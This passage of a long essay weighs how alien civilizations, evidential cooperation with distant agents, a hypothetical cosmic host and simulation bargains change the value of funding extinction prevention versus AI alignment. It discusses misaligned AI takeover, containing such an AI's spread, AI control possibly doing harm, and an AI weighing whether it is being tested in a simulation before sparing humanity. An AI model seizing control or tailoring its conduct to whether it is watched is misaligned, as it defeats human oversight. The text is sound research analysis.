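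- If a civilization appears once per 10¹⁰ stars, there should be about 10¹² of them. At least one would almost certainly have reached us by now, so we can reject this hypothesis.
- If a civilization appears once per 10²⁰ stars, there should be about 100. It isn't surprising that none has reached us yet, but we would probably meet some if we expanded.
- If a civilization appears once per 10³⁰ stars, we are probably alone.

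A universe far larger than the part we can see would contain 10¹⁰ times as many copies of our civilization if civilizations appeared once per 10²⁰ stars rather than once per 10³⁰. SIA, the rule that favours worlds with many observers like us, therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the more crowded universe by 10¹⁰. Someone who rejects SIA but regards herself as choosing for all her copies reaches the same practical conclusions, because her choice has 10¹⁰ times as many instances in the crowded universe. Finnveden prefers this second approach, which requires him to assume that value simply adds up across copies.

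His full calculation uses about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets from which a civilization could have reached our galaxy by now. Since none has, the fraction of planets that produce an intergalactic civilization is very unlikely to exceed 10⁻¹⁵. Counting copies raises the estimate towards that limit, and the median is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that rate we would expect about 0.7 civilizations to have arrived already, so their absence is not very surprising.

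Finnveden then simulated civilizations spreading at 80% of the speed of light, each keeping whatever space it reached first. On average, Earth's descendants were first to only 5% of the space they could reach. If they never set out, aliens would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would stay empty. His summary rounds these shares to 70% and 30%, the source of the figure in the simple comparison.

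The 64% estimate is fairly stable, partly because changes in the assumptions cancel out. If there are more planets, for example, the absence of visitors implies that each is less likely to produce an intergalactic civilization, so the density of civilizations stays about the same. Changing the speed of travel, the history of planet formation and the time civilizations take to evolve gave shares from 49% to 81%. A reader who had worked on the problem with Bostrom doubted the precise numbers. Finnveden agreed that he had little confidence in some of them, but thought the share was probably between 30% and 95%. In the simple comparison, that range would make preventing an AI takeover between 1.4 and 20 times as valuable as preventing extinction.

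Being first to only 5% of reachable space matters much less for priorities. It divides the value of all long-term work by about 20, while estimates of the size of the future differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

### Riché's estimate

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) turns the argument into a model for setting priorities. Riché estimates how much of our space other civilizations would take if Earth never produced a space-faring civilization, and how much value they would create per unit of resources compared with ours. The product of the two is the fraction of our future's value that would still be created without us.

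*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) estimates that alien civilizations would take 84% of the resources humanity would leave unused if it went extinct. The estimate comes from measuring areas on graphs in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook's 2022 study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which builds on work by Hanson and colleagues. The paper uses Finnveden's 64% as a conservative alternative. It also assumes that aliens would create 90% as much value per unit of resources as humanity would, slightly below its author's own guess of 95–99%. Multiplying 84% by 90% gives about 0.75, so preventing extinction would lose about three quarters of its long-term value.

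The 90% compares aliens with what we can expect from Earth, including the chance that we fail to align AI. The simple comparison assumed that aliens would do as well as a humanity that succeeded. Riché's aliens can fail too, and his model takes this into account:

U = S·A|S + (1 − S)·C

where

- U is the expected value of what happens in our space;
- S is the probability that Earth produces a space-faring civilization;
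- A|S is the probability that this civilization is aligned, given that it exists;
- C is the expected value of what aliens do with the space if Earth produces no such civilization, which he sets at 0.75 × A|S.

An aligned civilization is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. In his more optimistic scenario, the probability of alignment, A, is 0.5. An aligned humanity always spreads through space (S|A = 1), and a misaligned AI does so half the time (S|not-A = 0.5). The overall probability of spreading, S, is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probability that a civilization that spreads is aligned, A|S, is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and C is 0.5.

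For each kind of work, the table shows how much U rises per unit of probability shifted. The column without aliens sets C to zero.

| Aim of the work | Without aliens | With aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Make it more likely that Earth produces a space-faring civilization | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keep a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.50 |
| Make that civilization more likely to be aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Divide effort equally between survival and alignment | 0.83 | 0.58 |

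Without aliens, survival is worth 0.67, the chance that the resulting civilization is aligned. With aliens, it is worth only 0.17, because we subtract the 0.5 that they would have created. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading into space gains nothing without aliens, but with them it leaves them space worth 0.5. Alignment is 1.5 times as valuable as survival without aliens and six times as valuable with them.

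If the chance of alignment is only 1%, improving alignment is still worth 1 when alien civilizations are counted. Counting them lowers the value of improving survival from 0.02 to 0.005 and raises the value of preventing a misaligned AI's spread from 0 to only 0.015. The increase is small because Riché links the aliens' prospects to ours, so their expected future is poor too.

These figures assume that each probability is equally easy to change. Riché also considers a version in which effort has less effect on probabilities near zero or one. In the optimistic scenario, the figure for survival then falls from 0.12 to 0.03, the figure for containment (keeping a misaligned AI from spreading) rises from 0 to 0.12, and the figure for alignment stays at 0.22. Containment is then worth about half as much as alignment, or about a fifth as much when the chance of alignment is 1%.

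In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Riché suggests containing a misaligned AI by training early AI systems to prefer not to settle space. Developers could remove that preference later if the systems accepted correction. But the plan has to work when training has failed to produce the goals developers wanted, and the same training may have failed to produce this preference too. The model shows how valuable containment would be if it worked, but gives no evidence that it would work.

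### When safety work could do harm

Riché speculates that, if alien futures are about as good as ours, some AI safety work could have negative value, though he considers this unlikely. His examples include AI control (restricting and monitoring systems that may be misaligned), preventing the misuse of AI and pausing its development. An early misaligned AI might be able to destroy humanity but not to survive afterwards or build spacecraft, which would leave our region of space to aliens. If safety work stopped that AI without improving alignment, a more capable misaligned AI might later take the region instead.

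In the optimistic scenario of his model, extinction leaves aliens a region worth 0.5 in expectation, so work that prevents extinction does long-term harm only if the civilization it saves has less than a 50% chance of being aligned. The average chance for a space-faring civilization from Earth is 67%, so the saved civilization would have to be clearly worse than average. That is conceivable, since a society that nearly lost control of a weak AI has shown that it is bad at alignment. But a narrow escape might also make people more careful and give researchers more time, which could raise the chance above 50% and make the work beneficial.

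The model also leaves out everyone alive today. A director who gives them independent weight would need much stronger evidence than a guess about what distant civilizations would do with our galaxy before she withheld money from work that might save eight billion people.

### Counting copies

The 84% depends heavily on whether we take our copies into account when we choose. Riché finds that other civilizations would recover most of our resources if we are evidential decision theorists, who rank acts by how good the news of doing them would be. This holds even if our choices are correlated only with those of our exact copies. If we are instead causal decision theorists who ignore our copies, he puts the recovered share below 50% using Cook's estimates and below 1% using Finnveden's.

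Aliens can have little effect on the value of preventing extinction, even for someone who thinks they are common. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we are alone and could settle all the space within reach, and a 50% chance that the universe is crowded and we would get 5% of that space. Someone who counts herself as one copy expects almost all her influence to come from the empty universe, where her descendants could settle far more space. The crowded universe contributes only 0.025 of the expected total of 0.525, or about 5%. So even if aliens would take all of our share in the crowded universe and use it as well as we would, preventing extinction loses only about 5% of its value. If she is 90% confident that the universe is crowded, it loses about 31%.

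Counting all the copies removes this effect, because the crowded universe contains more of them. Evidential decision theory is one reason to count them, and SIA is another. Finnveden points out that SIA leads to the same weights, so a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA should also expect aliens to take most of our space. People can mostly ignore the argument only if they reject SIA and also deny that they choose on behalf of their copies.

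Riché suggests that people who are unsure between the decision theories may have to follow the evidential one, because it gives them so many more copies to influence. He grants that this reasoning is not fully rigorous. It bases the decision on the theory with the larger stakes even if that theory is probably false, and it assumes value can be compared across the two theories on a common scale. A director who instead averages the two results, with equal confidence in each, would lower their estimate of the value of preventing extinction by about 40%.

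Part of his case does not depend on copies or aliens. Earth will probably stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve here after us and settle the same space. MacAskill wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably put the chance that a technologically capable species would evolve at 90%, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds it plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that builds up technology over generations. The chance also depends on what kills us, because a pandemic would leave most other animals alive, while some catastrophes would destroy all complex life.

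Later settlers would find fewer resources because some stars would have burned out. Riché roughly estimates that this would reduce the recovered share from 84% to 79%. The loss would be small if most usable energy came from sources other than stars, or if the next civilization also came from Earth.

### What others would do with the space

The 90% figure for similarity is much less well supported than the 84% figure. Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, which is that we should assume we are typical until we have evidence otherwise. He gives two reasons for not moving far from this assumption. First, we may know too little about how a species' origins affect what its descendants do billions of years later. Second, the path to becoming a space-faring civilization may be so demanding that only similar species complete it.

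If we knew nothing that distinguished humans from other civilizations, it would be reasonable to expect the same value from both. But we judge the outcome by our own values, which are more likely to resemble other humans' than aliens'. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make this argument in a passage Riché quotes, saying that what we would want after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Tomasik thinks humans may be unusually compassionate, but also that a future shaped by humans might contain more of what we recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that humans have extended moral concern to outsiders, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. We know of only one species that might settle space, so these observations can't establish whether humans would produce more value than aliens.

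Riché's 80% interval for the value of alien civilizations relative to ours is wide, from 0.25 to 2. At the low end, preventing extinction loses only 21% of its value (0.84 × 0.25). Above 1.19 (1/0.84), preventing extinction becomes harmful, because aliens would do more good with 84% of the space than we would with all of it. A decision made today depends on the average over these possibilities, and an average close to 1 still greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction. But the interval is so wide that the 75% figure is a rough guess.

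A participant in an EA Forum discussion of Riché's hypotheses raised another objection, that the best futures are far better than middling ones and we can steer our own future towards them but not the aliens'. Suppose an ideal use of space is worth 100 and an ordinary one is worth 1. If we have a 10% chance of achieving the ideal and aliens have a 1% chance, our future is worth 10.9 in expectation and theirs about 2. Their future is then worth only about 18% as much as ours, and preventing extinction loses about 15% of its value.

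Riché replied that his hypothesis compares the expected value of the two civilizations, and that our ability to improve ours is a separate question. Another participant objected that the two can't be separated so easily, because if we could substantially raise or lower the value of our future, it would be arbitrary to assume that the aliens' future is worth exactly what ours is worth now. Riché answered that this makes little difference while our efforts change the expected value of our future by less than about 1%. A change that small is plausible for one foundation, but less so for a whole generation of alignment research, which might, if it succeeded, make our prospects much better than a typical civilization's.

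Researchers also disagree about the value of misaligned AI. Riché sets it at zero as a compromise between those who think such an AI might create something good and those who expect it to cause harm. If we give a misaligned future the value *m* and assume that aliens produce such futures as often as we do, containment in the optimistic scenario gains 0.5 − 0.75*m*. It gains 0.125 if *m* is 0.5, and nothing if *m* is two thirds. Above two thirds, containment does harm, because it replaces an AI that would have done fairly well with aliens who would do slightly worse on average. If *m* is −1, so that the AI does as much harm as an aligned civilization would do good, containment gains 1.25, which is 2.5 times its gain when *m* is zero.

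Meeting other civilizations could change these results, since Finnveden's simulation assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space. If latecomers fight for it, our expansion could turn peaceful regions into contested ones by raising the number of civilizations that reach them from one to two or more. Finnveden estimates that the regions where this number would rise are together about 36% as large as all the space we would reach first. War there would reduce the value of our survival, while trade would increase it. He cites one view that civilizations will attack their neighbours out of fear, and another that defenders will be able to destroy whatever an attacker wants, which would remove the motive to attack.

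### How far the money would move

The director can turn these percentages into a budget by assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of spending on a cause buying the same amount of progress. It is then best to fund causes in proportion to their importance, so her original 40 and 40 imply that she considered extinction and alignment equally important. The table keeps 20 units for people alive today and divides the other 80.

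| Assumption | Value lost by preventing extinction | Extinction | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She counts one copy and gives even odds to a crowded universe | 4% | 39 | 41 |
| Aliens take 84%, but the best futures are far better than ordinary ones | 15% | 37 | 43 |
| She has equal confidence in counting one copy and counting all of them | 40% | 30 | 50 |
| Aliens take 64% and are 90% as good as we are | 58% | 24 | 56 |
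| Aliens take 84% and are 90% as good as we are | 75% | 16 | 64 |

In every row, between 1 and 24 units of money move from preventing extinction to alignment. Even the largest reduction gives the director no reason to abandon long-term work. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, pandemic preparedness would still do vastly more good than bednets even if it had only a quarter of its estimated value. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war also saves people alive today, and the alien argument does not reduce that benefit.

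Some funders have less money to move. By Riché's count, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. Under the same assumption about diminishing returns, if the biosecurity work were worth 75% less, Open Philanthropy would move about 3% of all its grants away from biosecurity.

In March 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* voted on a related question, whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of our extinction or to increasing the value of the futures in which we survive. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as extinction, because the debate's definition covered all intelligent life that originates on Earth. In the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, one voter argued that AI risk is almost entirely about the value of futures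 in which "we" survive, because AI systems would remain even if every human died.

That definition makes extinction much less likely. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written discussion of the vote. One participant put the chance of extinction this century well below 1%, since he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI running. MacAskill put the chance that we pass a point of no return towards such an extinction at 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubted that surviving AI systems would matter morally, and put the risk that a misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere at about 90% without an enforced moratorium.

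These estimates matter for Riché's model, which uses a 25% chance that Earth produces no space-faring civilization and so leaves plenty of room for improvement. If that chance were 3%, and probabilities near zero or one were harder to change, the same effort would raise the chance of survival only about a sixth as much. Preventing extinction would then be a fairly low priority even without considering aliens.

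Another of MacAskill's reasons to favour improving the future was that hardly anyone else will pay for it. He estimated from the US government's value for a statistical life that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But few people want to pay for better use of resources outside the solar system, or for making a misaligned AI's future less bad. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small risks could support the trillion-dollar estimate.

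Mogensen replied that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill thinks such a lock-in is more likely this century than extinction, but Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. If the director shares Mogensen's doubts, she should keep Tomasik's discount for alignment and move less money than the table suggests.

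## Estimating what dealings with distant agents would change

The alien argument concerns civilizations that could physically reach our region of space. Some writers also argue that agents we will never meet should affect how we build AI. We might cooperate with them because their choices mirror ours, respect norms that the most powerful of them share, or count on them to reward a misaligned AI for sparing us.

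### Cooperating without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) bases the case for ECL (helping distant agents as evidence that they help us) on a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate receive the same letter. Each can either give, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or keep, which adds $5 to their own. Each player receives $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by keeping than by giving.

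But the players also learn from the letter that they think alike, so an evidential decision theorist can reason as she would in the case of the two AI twins. If her giving raises each of the other 19 players' chances of giving by *d*, she expects an extra 19 × $2 × *d*, which is more than $5 if *d* is above about 13%.

Such reasoning rarely matters on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about how other people will behave. Oesterheld thinks it matters on a cosmic scale if five things are true:

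- The universe is large enough to contain very many agents who think about such problems.
- Some of them make decisions as we do but have different values.
- They care about what happens in our region, and we care about what happens in theirs.
- Each side can sometimes do a lot for the other's values at little cost to its own.
- Our choosing to help is evidence that they help too.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a flourishing society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Far away, someone who cares only about art and interesting things lives in a world that has plenty of both but where many creatures suffer. If they reason alike and each helps the other's cause, both get much more of what they want.

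The third premise does not hold for many people. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an explainer sympathetic to ECL, concedes that the proposal assumes we care about events outside our reach. A director who wants only to help people on Earth has no reason to take part.

In Oesterheld's simplest model, *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can create *b* units of value by its own standards, or create *B* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect to be helped by *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* agents, and so to receive *kB*. Helping is better when *kB* exceeds *b*. If *k* is 1, an agent should give up one unit by its own standards to create anything more than one unit for a stranger.

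In this model, *n* cancels out, so a larger universe does not make helping more worthwhile. It contains more helpers, but also proportionally more agents for them to help. Oesterheld calculates that if our cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more to do so. But those ten million divide their help among a billion sets of values. With a correlation that weak, helping a single stranger is worthwhile only if the stranger gains at least 100 times as much as we lose.

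Oesterheld denies that ECL is a bet on a tiny probability, because a billion nearly independent 1% chances make some extra cooperation almost certain. This is right if the correlations exist. But if we are wrong about decision theory or about how our choices relate to other agents' choices, we are wrong about all billion cases at once, so the large number of cases does not reduce this risk.

### Whose choices match ours

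Some distant agents might do the opposite of what we do, in which case our helping would be evidence that they don't help. Oesterheld argues that this cannot be the usual pattern in a large group. If A and C each always do the opposite of B in a yes-or-no choice, then A and C always do the same thing. For such choices among *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs, a measure of how much their choices move together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is practically zero for a million agents.

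A more serious objection, from DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), is that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Someone deciding whether to compromise asks whether it serves her values. A distant agent with the same values faces the same question, but one with other values has to weigh different facts and may reach a different answer. In reply to a similar worry, Oesterheld argued that a decision procedure can be combined with almost any values, so agents with very different goals could still reason alike.

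An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are a million agents with your values and a million with another set. Each agent can keep its resources, which is worth one unit by its own values, or share them, which is worth three units by the other group's values. Your decision to share raises the chance that another agent shares by 50 percentage points if it has your values, and by the amount in the first column if it has the other set.

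| Rise in the other side's chance of sharing | Units your values lose | Units your values gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | +1,000,000 |
| 20 points | 500,000 | 600,000 | +100,000 |
| 10 points | 500,000 | 300,000 | −200,000 |
| 1 point | 500,000 | 30,000 | −470,000 |

In the last two rows, an evidential decision theorist should keep her resources, because sharing them is mainly evidence that agents on her own side give theirs away too. Making both populations a hundred times larger would multiply every number by 100 without changing any signs. In the last row, sharing is worthwhile only if it does more than 50 times as much good for the other side as the sharer gives up.

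DiGiovanni thinks his doubt applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences too. If he is right about superintelligences, leaving the whole matter to our more capable successors would help less than Oesterheld hopes.

### What ECL would change in AI work

Even agents who agree to cooperate must decide how to divide the gains. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who own cakes and cannot communicate. The first has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, and likes vanilla twice as much. The second has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Without any exchange, they get 3, 3 and 1 units of enjoyment. One redistribution gives them 5, 4 and 2, and another gives them 5, 8 and 1.5. Both leave every player better off, but the third player prefers the former and the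 second player prefers the latter.

Oesterheld proposes that every cooperator maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with weights chosen so that each gains equally. This requires some idea of what distant agents want, which he suggests getting by studying biological and cultural evolution. The conclusions can change with assumptions about those agents' values. He notes that if enough distant agents had the harsh values that survivors of a nuclear war might develop, cooperating with them could mean sabotaging peace between nuclear powers. He doesn't find this plausible, because it depends on a chain of doubtful assumptions.

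Oesterheld prefers making sure that advanced AI reasons well about decision theory to directly programming it to serve aliens. If the argument for ECL is wrong, an AI with alien values would be much worse for us than an AI with our own. An AI that reasoned well about decision theory could identify distant values better than we can, and could stop compromising if it found that there was nobody to compromise with.

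Developers would still have to give the AI good values. If *m* equally powerful civilizations all build AIs that compromise with one another, each civilization determines 1/*m* of the goals of each of the *m* AIs. Its total influence is the same as if it determined all the goals of one AI, so alignment is worth as much as it would be without the compromise.

Oesterheld also proposes giving AI systems goals that make compromise with others easy, as a backup in case alignment fails. Finnveden develops this idea in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. Developers could try to avoid training AI systems to be spiteful or unwilling to compromise over values, so that even a misaligned AI would treat other civilizations better. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* estimates that ECL makes work on how AI treats aliens 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, and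 finds that ECL does not significantly reduce the value of alignment work.

Suppose the director already spends 2 of her 40 alignment units on this kind of work and, as before, funds causes in proportion to their importance. Multiplying the work's importance by 1.5 would raise its budget to about 3 units. Multiplying it by ten would raise the budget to about 16, with 33 left for preventing extinction and 31 for other alignment work. If she gave equal credence to the tenfold increase and to no increase, the work would get about 10. These are large changes for a small field, which might not be able to spend the money well.

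ECL could also change how people on Earth treat one another's goals. *Implications of ECL* suggests that longtermists who want to create good futures and those who mainly want to prevent terrible ones should care more about each other's values, since both outlooks probably exist elsewhere.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a future society of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Suppose she values a galaxy of the shared good only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of her simulations. If she chooses alone, she will choose the simulations. But if all million people choose the shared good, she gets a thousand times as much value as she would from a galaxy of her simulations. Forethought tentatively favours encouraging ECL, which might bring about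 this result where contracts could not.

ECL is no longer a research priority for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, according to the organization's *Overview*. The change does not refute the argument, but it suggests that even a sympathetic research group found better uses for its limited money.

### Betting on evidential decision theory

Someone who thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong might still have reason to act on it. William MacAskill and his co-authors call this the *evidentialist's wager*. Suppose an altruist gives evidential decision theory a 1% credence and causal decision theory 99%. She can keep a resource or share it. If only effects count, keeping it does one unit more good. If her choice also counts as evidence, sharing indicates that a million similar agents share as well, each making the world one unit better by her values.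 She multiplies the stakes under each theory by her credence in it:

- For sharing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- For keeping: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

She would share even if her credence in evidential decision theory were only slightly above one in a million. The wager depends on her being an altruist, because a person who cares only about her own welfare gains nothing when distant agents do good.

The wager also requires a common scale of value for evidential and causal theory. Suppose one unit of value under evidential theory is worth *x* units under causal theory. The wager favours sharing only if 10,000*x* exceeds 0.99, so *x* must be above about one ten-thousandth. The natural choice is to set *x* at 1, because both theories can use the same account of which outcomes are good and differ only in the probabilities they attach to those outcomes. A life saved then counts equally under each.

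A causal decision theorist can reply that her choice does not produce the million units, so they were never at stake. One could also scale the theories so that the gap between the better and the worse option is the same size under each. The altruist would then compare 0.01 with 0.99 and should keep the resource. For combining the goals of distant agents, Oesterheld prefers a similar method that gives each set of values equal variance. Applying that method to the two decision theories here would also remove the factor of a million.

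Even with *x* at 1, the wager supports evidential reasoning, not ECL itself. If agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni suspects, evidential reasoning may favour keeping the resource. The million correlated agents would then strengthen the case for keeping it.

### Norms set by a cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks there probably is one, because it could exist in several ways. If we are in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite, or one of many, advanced civilizations almost certainly exist somewhere. A god would also count, as would a superintelligence that we build ourselves. If three such possibilities were independent and each had a 30% chance of being true,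 there would be a 66% chance that at least one was.

A host could influence us without being able to reach us. It could model how we behave and let that affect what it does in places that it controls and that might matter to us. Its members might share norms because advanced societies converge on similar values, or because they coordinate with one another. But Bostrom allows that they may act independently or be in conflict.

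He gives prudential and moral reasons to respect any norms they share. If other passengers in a sleeping compartment have asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you could force it shut. Guests may have reason to follow house rules they find odd. Beings far more knowledgeable than we are might also know more about morality.

Bostrom concludes that AI developers should aim for a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen. It would be cooperative and modest, contribute to the good of others, and not insist that human preferences prevail everywhere, though it might still use some of its resources for human purposes. He also suggests keeping options open until we, or our successors, know more about what the host wants.

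Bostrom's analogies depend on communication. Train passengers can ask for the window to stay open, and hosts can tell guests the rules. But no cosmic host has told us anything, and Bostrom acknowledges that we often do not know what its norms require. If we think a norm is equally likely to favour or oppose an action, it gives us no reason either way. If we put the odds at 55 to 45, it counts for a tenth as much as it would if we were certain.

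Bostrom says it is unclear how alignment affects an AI's acceptability to the host, and his discussion shows how easily the conclusion could reverse. He observes that humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with human values would therefore be satisfied with limited resources, which might make it a better neighbour than a misaligned AI that wanted everything. The host would then want us to solve alignment. But if most of the host's members are misaligned AIs that share one goal, they might welcome another AI with that goal.

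Bostrom is somewhat more confident about timing. A host that wants a new cooperative superintelligence would dislike delays that make us much more likely never to build one. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a leading developer voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms and resumes before competitors overtake it. In the other, opponents of AI win a global moratorium, which may gain support and become permanent. He expects the host to mind the second more. This argument gives a director little reason to oppose a moratorium, because it depends on guesses about what an unknown host wants and leaves out most of what matters to people on Earth. Bostrom says he has not tried to cover every factor in an overall assessment.

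The idea still has some use in choosing what kind of AI to build. Bostrom expects superintelligences to discover prudential reasons for respecting cosmic norms on their own, but they will act on moral reasons only if they have moral motivations. Developers may therefore have the most influence by giving an AI a cooperative character that is satisfied with limited resources. Developers have good reasons to do this even if no host exists.

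### Ordinary decency on a cosmic scale

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks we can work out something about shared norms without hearing from other civilizations. He thinks people have paid too much attention to strange bargains between pairs of distant civilizations that simulate each other. He argues that it would be easier for a civilization to reason about what a wide range of others could accept, much as he thinks moral philosophy already does. He expects this reasoning to lead to familiar norms such as honesty, nonviolence and respect for boundaries, and calls the result acausal normalcy. Under such norms, an alien civilization should get our consent before visiting Earth, just as a visitor should get yours before entering your home.

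In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch defines a test for such norms. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating, by choosing the answer they expect others to choose. Critch imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings trying to give the same answer to a moral question, using only the question and their general knowledge of the pressures that shape successful civilizations. If they would converge on "bad" when asked about stealing, stealing is bad in this sense.

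A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* objected that the answer depends on how one divides the question. A civilization that steals only from outsiders might accept that stealing from its own members is bad but think that stealing from outsiders is good. This matters for AI because we most need to know how a powerful civilization or AI should treat outsiders who cannot defend themselves.

Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding artists who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent beings every year. This is a hard case for any theory of cosmic norms. The artists would violate a norm against crossing boundaries without consent if their victims' consent counts. If the norm is only an agreement among civilizations able to reason about such agreements, it might cover the artists but not their victims. Oesterheld points out that distant agents might judge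 our civilization harshly for its treatment of animals.

Critch's argument is most convincing when it supports norms that people already accept, where it adds little to ordinary ethics. He does not think AI systems would discover and follow such norms automatically, or offer the norms as a solution to AI safety. A director who finds the argument persuasive has a little more reason to fund AI systems that respect consent, but the argument does not justify taking money from alignment.

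### Paying a misaligned AI to spare us

The last proposal is that a misaligned AI that has seized control might spare humanity because it suspects it is in a simulation whose creators will reward it for doing so. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later called it "anthropic capture". The AI researcher Nate Soares argued that neither decision theory nor clever simulation arguments will save us, and Matolcsi replied that Soares had refuted only weaker versions of the proposal.

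In Matolcsi's version, a civilization that succeeds at alignment later runs many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators test whether it lets the humans live freely on Earth and binds itself never to harm them. It must do this before it is clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators give ten real planets to an AI that passes, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

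Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and believes with probability *r* that it is in such a simulation. By sparing humanity, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It should spare us if 10*r* > 1 − *r*, or when *r* exceeds about 9%.

Soares points out that we cannot get half the universe from an AI by offering its simulated copies less than half. Matolcsi agrees, and proposes asking the AI for only one planet in return for more than one. Soares also objects that a surviving civilization would have to guess which of many strange goals an AI elsewhere has. Matolcsi's simulators avoid this problem because they can observe the AI and give it whatever it values. Both reject threats. Matolcsi considers it wrong to threaten an AI with what it most hates, and thinks Soares may be right that a smart AI would refuse to give in. An AI that gave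 in to threats from imagined simulators would also endanger its developers, since other simulators could demand terrible things from it.

### How often alignment must succeed

Only worlds where alignment succeeds can reward an AI for sparing humanity. Suppose a share *p* of worlds like ours succeed, and each of these runs *N* simulations and gives the AI *R* planets for each simulation in which it spares humanity. For every world that succeeds, (1 − *p*)/*p* worlds fail, and sparing humanity means giving up one planet in each of them. If the AI weighs all these cases equally, the bargain is worth accepting only if *N* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Running more simulations lets the successful worlds offer less in each, but does not reduce the total they must give.

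Leaving Earth habitable could slow the AI's expansion, so the AI may give up more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach. The last column of the table uses that upper limit.

| Share of worlds where alignment succeeds | Planets each successful world must pay | Share of its resources if sparing us costs a year |
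|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 | 9 in 100 million |
| 1% | 99 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about a million | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | all of them |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² | far more than all of them |

Soares used the figure in the last row to show how the bargain could fail. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the survivors could hardly buy back a single star. He also warned that a 20% credence in success doesn't mean 20% of worlds succeed, since the outcome may already be practically settled. Matolcsi replies that the relevant share could be counted across all civilizations roughly similar to ours, some of them much better coordinated, rather than only from our position today.

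The payment needed also depends on the AI's uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that alignment is easy, so that 90% of worlds succeed, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that practically none do. For each successful world it expects 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, failures, so a total payment of about five planets would be enough. If the AI then worked out that alignment is that hard, no affordable payment would be enough, which is why Matolcsi wants it to bind itself early. He also suggests that simulators could tamper with an AI's estimate of *p*, so that an AI in the real world could not rely on its own calculation.

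Matolcsi lists several other ways the bargain could fail. The simulations might not be convincing, or the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all. It might want something so terrible that no decent civilization would provide it, or it might not take such arguments seriously. An AI in a hurry to seize power could still use weapons of mass destruction, since losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter little compared with winning. The proposal also raises a moral problem, because the simulations may contain beings who suffer. Matolcsi would fill the simulations with actors or unconscious imitations where possible, and otherwise give the inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make them glad they were created.

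### Whether alignment becomes less urgent

Even if the bargain works, it barely reduces the long-term value of alignment, because humanity keeps only one planet and the AI takes the rest of the reachable universe. The successful worlds must also give up more planets than the failed ones save, so Matolcsi grants that it is a bad deal for someone who only wants to maximize total value. He still supports it because he does not want his friends and their children to die.

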